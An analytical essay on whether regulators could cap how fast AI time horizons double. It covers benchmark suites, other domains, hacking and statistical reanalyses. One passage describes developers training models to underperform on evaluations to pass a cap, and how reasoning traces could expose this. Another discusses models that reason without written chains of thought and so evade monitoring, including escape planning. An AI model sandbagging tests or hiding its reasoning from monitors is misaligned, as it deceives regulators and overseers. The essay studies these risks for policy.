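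For a cap, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size, because a constant gap cancels out of the ratio. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations. If that is right, a model with twice the horizon in METR's tests has made a smaller advance in ordinary work, and a doubling cap is stricter than it seems. However, four months of data from one company is limited evidence.

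One reason for a growing gap could be how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's suites are mostly tasks of that kind. METR keeps most of its tasks private and tests open models only through providers that agree not to retain the data. These precautions protect against leaks, but models can still get better at METR's tasks by training on similar problems.

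Companies now have a reason to train for the test, because long horizons make good publicity. Under a cap, a company would want its new model to score low enough to pass, and could train it to do badly on tasks like METR's or recommend a scaffold that doesn't suit it. The company would also gain from inflating the horizon of the model it was about to use as the reference, because that would raise the limit for the next one. It could do this cheaply by training a permitted model heavily on short coding problems just before the model is tested.

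METR would have some ways to catch a model that underperforms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. A large difference in performance between the regular and railfree versions, or reasoning about how to fail, would justify another test. But companies give this access voluntarily, so a cap would have to require it.

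### Freezing the suite

The simplest way to keep ratios comparable is to forbid changes to the suite for a fixed period. Every model is then measured on the same tasks, and developers know in advance which tasks count.

A frozen suite is useful only while it can measure the limit. If its reliable range ends at C hours and the reference model's horizon is H hours, it can check

log₂(C/H)

doublings in a row, rounded down. When METR introduced TH1.1, the longest horizon on it was Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, and the range turned out to end at 16. The formula gives 1.6, so the suite could have supported one doubling. METR already considered it nearly saturated in February. If a law had frozen it for a year, the regulator would have spent most of the year unable to judge the strongest models.

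An effective cap would slow the growth of horizons, so each suite would last longer. With a minimum interval of seven months per doubling, three doublings would take at least 21 months. To stay frozen that long, starting from a reference model with a 40-hour horizon, a suite would need to measure horizons reliably up to 320 hours, or about two months of human work, and include some longer tasks. Nobody has built such a suite, and timing people on it would be extremely expensive. Freezing the tasks for one interval at a time is more realistic.

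Freezing would also preserve mistakes. TH1 had 15 tasks that METR later removed, and its curve fitting contained an error until March 2026. The law could allow corrections within the frozen period as long as METR applied them to both models. Some corrections would still change a ruling, but both horizons would change for the same reason.

### Measuring older models again

METR will eventually have to replace the suite. It can then test some models on both the old suite and the new one and, in principle, use the results to convert old horizons into new ones.

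The change from TH1 to TH1.1 can be used to test this. Suppose METR had measured GPT-5 only on TH1, at 138 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 only on TH1.1, at 320 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon would then appear 2.3 times as long as GPT-5's. Three other recent models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Opus 4, have horizons on both suites, and theirs rose by about 17% on average (using the geometric mean). Applying the same increase to GPT-5 gives 162 minutes and lowers the ratio to 1.97. That is closer to the ratio of 1.5 that METR found when it measured both models on TH1.1, but still well above it.

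The conversion fails because GPT-5 gained far more from the new tasks than the other models did. Adding the two versions of GPT-4 to the comparison makes the conversion even less accurate. Their horizons fell so much that the average change becomes a 15% decrease, which gives a ratio of 2.7. The models used for the conversion should therefore be about as strong as the model it is applied to, and even then the result for an individual model can be off by a third.

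A regulator can avoid most of this by testing the reference model itself on the new suite. It needs only the ratio between two models, not a conversion for every other model. In this example, METR would have spent one or two weeks testing GPT-5 and found the ratio of 1.5 directly.

However, the reference model has to be available. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on TH1. It left out some because they had too little influence on the trend to be worth the effort, some because companies had withdrawn them from public use, and very old ones because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR managed to run the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before OpenAI retired them. A law with a horizon cap would have to require developers to keep each reference model available until its successor had been tested on the current suite.

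It would also have to specify which suite counts. With GPT-5 as the reference, a doubling cap sets the limit at 276 minutes on TH1 and 428 on TH1.1. Opus 4.5 exceeds the TH1 limit by 13 minutes but is well below the TH1.1 limit. A regulator that could choose the suite after seeing both results could decide whether a model complies. A new suite should therefore take effect only at the start of an interval, on a date that developers know before they begin training.

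Re-measuring the reference works less well for a cap that compares every model with one fixed starting model. After a few years, the starting model may be too weak to get a useful score on the new tasks, in which case the regulator has to multiply ratios from successive suites. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1. If the regulator used TH1 for the first part of that period and TH1.1 for the rest, the total would depend on which model it used to join them. It would be 38-fold with GPT-5, 55-fold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 140-fold with the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The highest and lowest of these totals differ by nearly two doublings, or more than a year of waiting under a seven-month interval. Averaging over several models near the join would reduce the influence of an unusual one such as GPT-5, but it wouldn't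 show which suite's total was right.

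## Horizons in other kinds of work

A horizon cap based on software tasks doesn't directly limit how fast models improve at anything else. In other kinds of work, horizons have been up to 100 times shorter than in software, and their doubling times have ranged from about 2 to 20 months. For some work, task length predicts success so poorly that a horizon has no useful meaning. A regulator who wants to slow AI progress in general would have to choose which abilities to measure and how to combine the results.

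### METR's comparison of benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for other kinds of work using nine existing benchmarks, with almost no new experiments. The benchmarks had public scores for many leading models and some basis for guessing how long the tasks take people.

The guesses at how long tasks take people were much rougher than the times in METR's own suite. For MATH, a set of contest problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa was timed on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, METR assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long Kwa had needed for similar ones when preparing for job interviews.

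| Kind of work | Benchmarks | Basis for the human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Times noted by two experts per question | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, mock AIME exams | One researcher's times; the exam's time limit | As above | As above |
| Software | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench | Mostly timed people; one researcher's rule of thumb | As above | As above |
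| Using a computer's screen or browser | OSWorld, WebArena | Recordings of people doing the tasks | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Distance and assumed speed | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Length of the video | Not meaningful | – |

*METR's results by kind of work, as of the first half of 2025.*

METR counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success at a one-hour task. It measured Tesla's system rather than Waymo's, which is probably far ahead, because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

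A cap of one doubling every seven months would not have limited driving, because its horizon grows by a factor of only 1.3 in that time. If an ability's horizon doubles every two months, it grows 11-fold in seven months, and the cap would have held it to less than a fifth of that level.

METR considered a horizon meaningful only if longer tasks were clearly harder for models. It excluded a benchmark if the slope β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

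Video questions failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, which mostly reflects how little the length matters. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of a video are needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as a question about a short one. (These tests used the length of the video. A person can skip through an hour-long video in minutes, so measured human times might predict success better.)

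Even where a horizon is meaningful, the ratio between two models' horizons depends heavily on the slope. METR assumes a slope of 0.6 for benchmarks that report only an overall score. The true slope on LiveCodeBench is much steeper, and when METR tried assuming 0.6 there, the estimated horizons grew too fast. If the true slope were 1.2, a fourfold increase calculated with 0.6 would actually be a doubling.

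The same problem would affect newer results on computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no horizon for either. The increase corresponds to a horizon ratio of about 1.5 if β is 0.6 and the tasks are of similar length. If β is 0.3, the ratio is 2.1, which would exceed a doubling cap.

### Office work judged by workers

The benchmarks in METR's comparison are still far from ordinary jobs. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took tasks for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* from the US Department of Labor's catalog of what workers do. They kept tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote about 12,000 examples of more than 6,600 tasks. They gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 based on how they thought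 a manager would see them. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, the slope was four times as steep. The slope in their own data is about 0.08 per doubling of task length, far below the 0.25 that METR requires.

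The tasks fell into 22 groups of occupations, and in half of these the slope against task length was indistinguishable from zero. In legal work, models even did slightly better on longer tasks, though that is probably chance. Subject matter doesn't seem to be the main reason the results differ from METR's, because the curve was nearly as flat for computer and mathematical occupations as for management.

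Mertens and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while their own tasks are open-ended.

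The format may also play a part. The prompt gave the models all the necessary information, and they had to answer in at most 700 words. If a person spends much of a ten-hour task finding that information, the model skips that work. In METR's own suite, too, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for models hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

The curve is so flat that a small change in the standard for answers moves the horizon enormously. The fitted curves give a 50% horizon of about 100 hours if answers only have to be usable, 2.6 hours if they have to match an average worker's, and a fifth of a second if they have to be better than that.

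The growth figures have the same problem. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. The log-odds rose by about 0.44. Dividing by the slope gives the number of doublings:

- At 0.08 per doubling, the slope for office tasks, the horizon doubled 5.4 times and grew about 43-fold.
- At 0.6 per doubling, the slope METR assumes, the horizon doubled 0.7 times and grew by a factor of 1.7.

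So the same ten-point improvement can comply with a doubling cap or exceed it more than 20 times over. Mertens and colleagues put the doubling time at 2.7 months, shorter than METR's for software, but warn that a nearly flat curve can produce a very short doubling time from almost no progress. They prefer to track the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year depending on task length. That seems right, and a regulator limiting progress in office work would do better to cap the success rate than the horizon.

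### Cyberattacks

A horizon cap suits hacking better, because hacking is closer to the harm a regulator would want to prevent and its tasks often have a clear goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates horizons from self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. Its May 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that by February 2026 it had revised this estimate to 4.7 months for models since late 2024.

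The revision alone would have changed the effect of a cap of one doubling every seven months. If the horizon doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in seven months, so the cap has no effect on the average pace. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in seven months, and the cap would cut that factor by nearly a third.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out well above the trend, and AISI ranks their gains among the largest it has seen. But only six of the test's tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI couldn't put a useful upper limit on the models' horizons because it couldn't tell how much longer a task would have to be before they started to fail.

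AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, because without that limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. In its larger simulations it allows up to 100 million. Newer models gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so a tight limit probably understates the ratio between their horizons. AISI has since found that raising the limit also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. A horizon cap for hacking would therefore have to specify the token limit, and developers would want it kept low.

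Mythos Preview also improved without a change of name. AISI tests whether models can carry out multi-step attacks on two simulated company networks. An early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the second network, but a later version succeeded in three of ten attempts. A cap that applied only to newly named models would not have covered the later version.

AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer horizon, but the models have kept improving. On December 1, 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking simulation AISI has built.

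### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. A model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down is more difficult to monitor. Researchers measure this ability with a separate horizon, based on questions that the model must answer immediately.

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a large jump in the time horizon without a chain of thought (CoT), the usual name for written reasoning. The test used 37 benchmarks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, with tasks including mathematics, logic puzzles, chess problems and spotting sabotage by other models. In 31 of the benchmarks, the answer is a single token. Astra was instructed to begin with the final answer and not to plan or check anything.

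The post puts Astra's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably around 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5, released about five months earlier, had a horizon of 3 minutes. *Think Fast* had forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra probably reached the 2028 level more than a year early and may have reached the end-of-decade level too. AISI got a similar figure of 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

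If the true figure is 15 to 40 minutes, the horizon ratio is between 5 and 13. Ordinary progress in software, at one doubling every 3.6 months, would give a ratio of about 2.6 over the same five months.

The exact ratio is very uncertain, though, because much of the test had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. With so few failures, the logistic curve is nearly flat and the calculated horizon is far too long. The researchers tried to correct this by adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assuming Astra would fail all of them.

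| Method | Astra's 50% horizon | Ratio to GPT-5.5's 3 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-answer benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours | 50 |
| With ten imaginary benchmarks added | 19 minutes | 6 |
| Without the benchmarks that Astra saturates | 9 minutes | 3 |
| Median of the 16 benchmarks with a usable horizon | 2 to 3 minutes | 0.7 to 1 |

*Four ways to calculate Astra's horizon without written reasoning.*

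The post's appendix recommends comparing the last of these figures with GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, which shows no jump. But that comparison sets a median of separate horizons against a horizon from one curve through all the benchmarks, and it leaves out the tests on which Astra improved to a nearly perfect score. A reader also objected to the imaginary benchmarks, asking what evidence there was that Astra would fail every task in them. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles and that a horizon of many hours would be implausible. They admitted that the method was "not super principled".

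The raw scores are better evidence that something changed. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of nearly 20 percentage points. Scores rose from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and from 39% to 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. Some of the gain may come from a new prompt that was better at getting immediate answers.

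Small changes to the test also affect the score. When the researchers added a meaningless list of numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's score on the competition problems rose by another 12 points. The extra text presumably lets the model do more computation before it answers. A cap on this ability would have to specify such details as carefully as a software cap specifies the scaffold.

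Readers of the post disagreed about how dangerous the jump is. One thought it might make Astra impossible to monitor in the ways that matter, because a person can think up an escape plan in a few minutes. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour isn't enough for serious long-term planning if companies monitor their models competently, but still found the trend very worrying.

### One domain, an average or the largest ratio

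The ratio of Astra's software horizon to GPT-5.5's is unknown. If it were exactly two, Astra would have complied with a doubling cap on software, even if its horizon without written reasoning had grown 5- to 13-fold. A regulator could respond to such gaps in three ways.

The simplest option is to accept that horizons differ between domains and cap only one. Software is the obvious choice, since METR has the most data there and automated AI research depends on it. Capping software would probably also slow related abilities. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. But a developer that reached the software limit could shift its effort to uncapped abilities, and some of these, such as the research judgment that Kinniment and colleagues tested, have no horizon to cap.

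Another possibility is to cap an average over many domains. The regulator would have to average the ratios rather than the horizons, because the longest horizons would dominate an average of horizons. Suppose the horizon is 600 minutes in software and 12 minutes in computer use. If the computer-use horizon grows tenfold and the software horizon stays the same, the average horizon rises by only 18%.

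Averaging the ratios can also hide a large jump. If the horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 in eight domains and 20 in a ninth, the geometric mean is 1.6, which is within a doubling cap, while the ordinary mean is 3.3, which exceeds the cap. An average's main advantage is that it is less noisy than a single ratio. If each of nine ratios could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are unrelated, the geometric mean could be wrong by a factor of only about 1.4. An average therefore suits a regulator who wants to limit the general pace of progress, but works badly against a sudden jump in one dangerous ability.

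To catch such a jump, the regulator could apply the cap to the largest ratio in any domain. A model would then have to pass every test, and each test is another chance to stop it by mistake. Suppose there are nine independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of stopping a model that is actually within the limit. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37.

More than a third of compliant models that are right at the limit in all nine domains would be held back. Models further below the limit would be held back less often. Errors that affect several tests in the same way would also lower the share, but tests with separate tasks have mostly separate errors.

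The regulator could make each test more lenient, but it would then miss more violations. If 95% of measured ratios are within a factor of two of the truth, keeping false alarms at 5% with a single test means allowing measured ratios of up to 3.6. To keep the overall rate at 5% with nine tests, each test can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.6%, so the regulator has to allow measured ratios of up to 4.9. The chance of catching a true fourfold increase in one domain then falls from 62% to 28%.

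Repeating any failed test on new tasks works better. If a model has to fail twice before the regulator stops it, the 37% falls to about 2%, and the chance of catching the fourfold increase is 39%. But the regulator would need a second set of tasks in every domain, and METR and AISI have had trouble finding enough long tasks for one.

A cap on the largest ratio would also give too much weight to abilities with flat curves. The horizon for the office tasks doubles every 2.7 months, so it grows sixfold in seven months. The cap would therefore block nearly every new model because of that domain, even though success rates on the office tasks are rising by less than one percentage point a month.

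The most workable design is probably a cap on the largest ratio across a few dangerous domains, such as software, hacking and problem-solving without written reasoning. Testing three domains would carry a 14% chance of a false alarm, before any retest. Each domain would need a suite with enough long tasks and a slope above METR's minimum of 0.25. Where no such suite exists, the regulator could instead limit how fast the success rate rises at a fixed task length. For office tasks, a limit of five percentage points a year would be roughly half the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured.

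## Is every doubling the same size? A reanalysis from October 2026

A doubling cap treats a rise in the horizon from 4 to 8 minutes as equal to a rise from 4 to 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it fails over part of the range. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for models than shorter ones, so a small improvement in ability can multiply the horizon several times. But METR's published horizons follow the models' estimated ability closely, so doublings of those horizons represent more equal steps in ability than this result suggests. It is also unclear whether a cap should aim for equal steps in ability.

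### Turning human time into difficulty

By fitting a logistic curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the effect of each doubling from the data. Like Moss, they use item response theory, which estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from one table of passes and failures.

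The simpler of their two versions is

log-odds(success) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

As in METR's formula, t is the human time and a stronger model has a higher α. All models share one slope β, since a shared slope predicts better. The new function f converts human time into difficulty. If f were a straight line, the formula would be METR's with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and require only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. They fix the curve's value at the shortest and longest tasks so that a doubling of human time still adds one unit of difficulty on average.

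Barry had already tried splines for METR (2026), but they predicted no better than the straight line with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because each model had its own spline. With one spline for all 26 models, each part of the curve is fitted to far more results.

Their more elaborate version also allows a task to be harder or easier than is typical for its length, by adding to f(log₂ t) one deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. It gives repeated attempts less weight, because a model's sixth attempt at a task adds little information beyond the first five.

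A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian tested it on tasks it hadn't been fitted to. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group using a curve fitted to the other four. Two of their scores measure how close the predicted probabilities came to the actual passes and failures. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and every success on a longer one. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting large families, and both of their versions beat the straight line in all 12 comparisons.

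Much of the gain comes from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the gain is too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models, the new curves are nearly the same as the old one.

### A tenfold increase that changes little

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the suite but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

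Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 in the flat stretch and by 0.6 elsewhere (these slopes are invented). A tenfold increase in length is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a gain of 0.33 in log-odds, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a gain of about 2.

| Models | 50% horizon | Horizon ratio | Success on tasks at the old horizon | Success on tasks at the new horizon |
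| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 3 to 30 minutes | 10 | 50% to 58% | 42% to 50% |
| C to D | 30 minutes to 5 hours | 10 | 50% to 88% | 12% to 50% |

*Two steps with the same horizon ratio, using invented slopes.*

Model B is barely better than model A at any task, while model D reliably completes tasks that model C completed half the time. A cap on the ratio treats both steps the same. It could also block an ordinary improvement. A gain of 0.6 in log-odds would double the horizon elsewhere, but it would take a model with a 2-minute horizon across the whole flat stretch to 38 minutes, a 19-fold increase.

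It isn't clear why the curve is flat there, but possibly it's because human time doesn't reflect how much a person has to know. Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, raised this problem with a co-author of METR's original paper. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes most people a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation may take no longer for those who know how, yet the equation seems harder. If METR's short tasks vary a lot in the knowledge they need, their length will be a poor predictor of their difficulty.

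Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Models can already solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, but they still fail at fairly simple chores with several steps. Human time is meant to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein acknowledged that it still partly reflects expertise. One long task, breaking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

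*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, February 2026) seems to contradict the flat stretch. It applies item response theory to METR's older set of 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, estimating each task's difficulty only from which models passed it, and compares the estimates with the human times. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation, with each unit of difficulty multiplying the human time by about 2.26.

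The two results are compatible. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes about four doublings out of roughly 15 in the older suite, and a straight line can fit the whole range well while missing a flat part in the middle. But the flat part would make it harder for Liu and colleagues to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed. If a 3-minute task and a 25-minute task are equally hard for models, the models' results can't show which one takes people longer.

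### Why METR's published ratios hold up better

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the abilities, α, from their more elaborate version and plotted them on METR's chart. The two sets of points were almost identical. The abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and they are visibly closer to METR's figures than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons are.

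METR's straight line doesn't follow the flat stretch, so it is a poor guide to the task length at which a model like GPT-4o succeeds half the time. But a model's results on all the tasks determine the line, and the flat stretch is only a small part of the range, so the resulting number is a good summary of how the model does on the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian think it may be better to call this number an ability than a time horizon.

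This favors a horizon cap, as long as it uses METR's published figures. Adding a fixed amount to α multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on every task. Since the published horizons follow α, a doubling is nearly the same gain in ability wherever it occurs. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8. By this measure, the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to o1's 38 was about as large as the later rise from 38 minutes to GPT-5.2's six and a half hours. A regulator who switched to the corrected horizons would have more accurate task lengths, but the gain in ability per doubling would vary more.

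The match isn't perfect. For models spread evenly over eight doublings, about the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, an R² of 0.996 (the 99.6% above) leaves a typical discrepancy of about 11% in each horizon and 15% in the ratio of two horizons. That could change the outcome in a case close to the limit, but it is much smaller than the measurement error in the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

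The match may also not last. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as a coincidence, which would disappear if the true curve strayed further from a straight line. METR's data up to January's suite end at 30 hours, and there is no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the pattern. If two-week tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for models than two-day tasks, a modest improvement could take a model from completing two-day tasks to completing two-week ones. If such tasks made up a large part of a new suite, METR's straight line might then no longer follow ability. A plot of difficulty against human time would reveal this, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks on the straight line alone would not.

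### Capping ability instead

If the published horizon is useful because it tracks ability, a regulator could leave out human time and limit the rise in α directly. A rule equivalent to a doubling cap would let a new model's odds of success rise by at most a factor of 1.8. If one model passed 20% of a group of similar tasks, the next could pass up to 31%, and if it passed 50%, the next could pass up to 65%.

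This rule would work without timing people on the tasks, so errors in the human times would no longer affect the result. The regulator would still need tasks hard enough for the new model to fail some of them, and would have to test both models on the same tasks.

The drawback is a unit that few people can picture. A legislator can imagine a model that does a day's work, but not a gain of 0.6 in log-odds. Ability has no natural zero, so the rule could limit the difference between two models, but it would be meaningless to call one twice as able as another. The numbers are also arbitrary. GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number by a similar method, went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale.

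An ability cap also depends on the assumption in Nguyen and Fithian's formula that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Liu and colleagues instead estimate this sharpness for each task. If it varies, the same gain in ability might triple a model's odds of success on one task and hardly change them on another, and the limit of 1.8 would describe only an average.

A regulator could use both kinds of cap together, stating the limit as a horizon ratio, which people can understand, and also calculating the gain in ability. If the two results differed by much, the new model's horizon would probably lie in a part of the suite where task length doesn't track difficulty closely, and the regulator could look at those tasks before ruling.

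### Lewis's objection to every scale

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real software work and that a single number can describe a model's ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that any such number can measure the size of an advance. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like these, so scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

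A student who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would call the first student 50% better. People care about capability in general. To infer it from a score, we first infer the skill that the test measures, then infer general capability from that skill. The ranking will be right if both inferences are fairly reliable, but the size of the gap will be right only if both are almost exact.

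Item response theory has the same problem, because its step sizes come from the logistic curve. On that curve, an improvement from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 88% to 95%. A different curve would weight them differently, and benchmark data are too noisy to show which curve is right. When Epoch AI's researchers replaced the logistic curve in their index with a straight line cut off at both ends, the line fitted about equally well. Chess ratings switched curves because the new one better matched how often weaker players win, but chess has far more results to test the curves against.

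GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 show how much the choice of scale matters.

| Scale | GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes added to the 50% horizon | 25 times as large |
| Doublings of the 50% horizon | 0.9 times as large |
| Epoch AI's index, early version | About twice as large |
| Many people's impression | Smaller |

*The same two steps on four scales. Horizons are from TH1.*

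Epoch AI's researchers suggested that their figure for the older models might be unreliable because few benchmarks cover those models. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no special explanation, since a step on the index need not match anyone's sense of how impressive a model is.

Lewis's most striking example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the 50% horizon. If capability were measured in minutes, this one update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. That absurd result is a reason not to add up minutes, but it is not an objection to a horizon cap, which counts doublings.

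Another of Lewis's arguments even supports counting doublings. People's completion times seem to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics might need minutes for an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but few people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. If time grows exponentially with difficulty, each doubling of time is an equal step in difficulty. This is roughly what Nguyen and Fithian found outside the flat stretch.

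Lewis also found that a model's horizon can be estimated quite well from the share of METR's tasks it passes, with one doubling for every six percentage points. This is about what we would expect if METR had spread its tasks evenly over the nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. On this suite, a doubling cap is therefore close to a rule that the next model can pass at most about 14 more of the 228 tasks. Put this way, the limit sounds much more modest, and its meaning clearly depends on which tasks METR chose.

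The choice of tasks could also have made progress seem to speed up in 2024. TH1.1 combines 66 very short tasks with 162 longer ones from two other collections. Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, which would make steady progress look faster once models reached them. Nguyen and Fithian assume that all tasks separate models equally sharply, so their estimates of model ability can't show whether Lewis is right, even though the estimates rise in step with METR's horizons.

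Readers who replied to Lewis mostly accepted the argument. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another pointed out that even the temperature scale is partly a convention. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, and one could defend a scale on which the step from 10 to 100 kelvin equals the step from 100 to 1,000. The reader said engineers deal with this by listing the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, then testing whether the measurements predict the outcomes.

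That standard seems right for a cap too. Laws limit noise in decibels, also a logarithmic scale, without requiring proof that each decibel adds the same annoyance. Lewis's argument means that supporters of a doubling cap can't defend it by saying that every doubling adds the same amount of capability. They would have to show that the limit predicts something they care about.

### Equal steps in danger

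Supporters might care whether testers' experience with the old model still applies to the new one. Equal steps in ability are a sensible aim for that purpose. If the odds of success rise by a factor of 1.8 on every task, testers know roughly what to expect, whether the horizon is minutes or hours.

If the aim is to limit harm, the steps should be equal in danger, and this doesn't follow from equal steps in ability. Take the same 1.8-fold rise in the odds on three groups of tasks:

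| Success rate before | Success rate after | Change in successes | Change in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.8% | 81% more | 1% fewer |
| 50% | 65% | 29% more | 29% fewer |
| 95% | 97.2% | 2% more | 44% fewer |

Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with scientific breakthroughs, where even a rare success could be transformative. Dangerous uses differ in the same way, so a single limit on task length can't restrict them all equally. A criminal with many targets gains most from the change in the top row, while a model that would be exposed by a single mistake gains most from the change in the bottom row.

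In his interview with Filan, Rein said METR worries most about models speeding up AI research. If models did most of that work, capabilities could advance so fast that a company's tests and monitoring stopped working before anyone noticed. The doubling from 4 to 8 minutes must have added almost nothing to this danger, because no model at that level could replace a researcher, but a doubling that let models take over most of a research team's work could add a great deal. Even then, Rein noted, a shortage of computing power or data might hold up progress. Nobody knows at what task length the danger rises most steeply.

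At very long horizons, the size of a doubling may change again. In its note on limitations, METR mentions an argument that an AI with fully general human-level abilities would have an infinite horizon. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, so each further doubling should eventually take less improvement than the last. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. With a 5% reduction, they would take 72 months. METR warns that a forecasting model from the group AI Futures is so sensitive to this assumption that its date for the first fully automated coder can move between 2028 and 2050.

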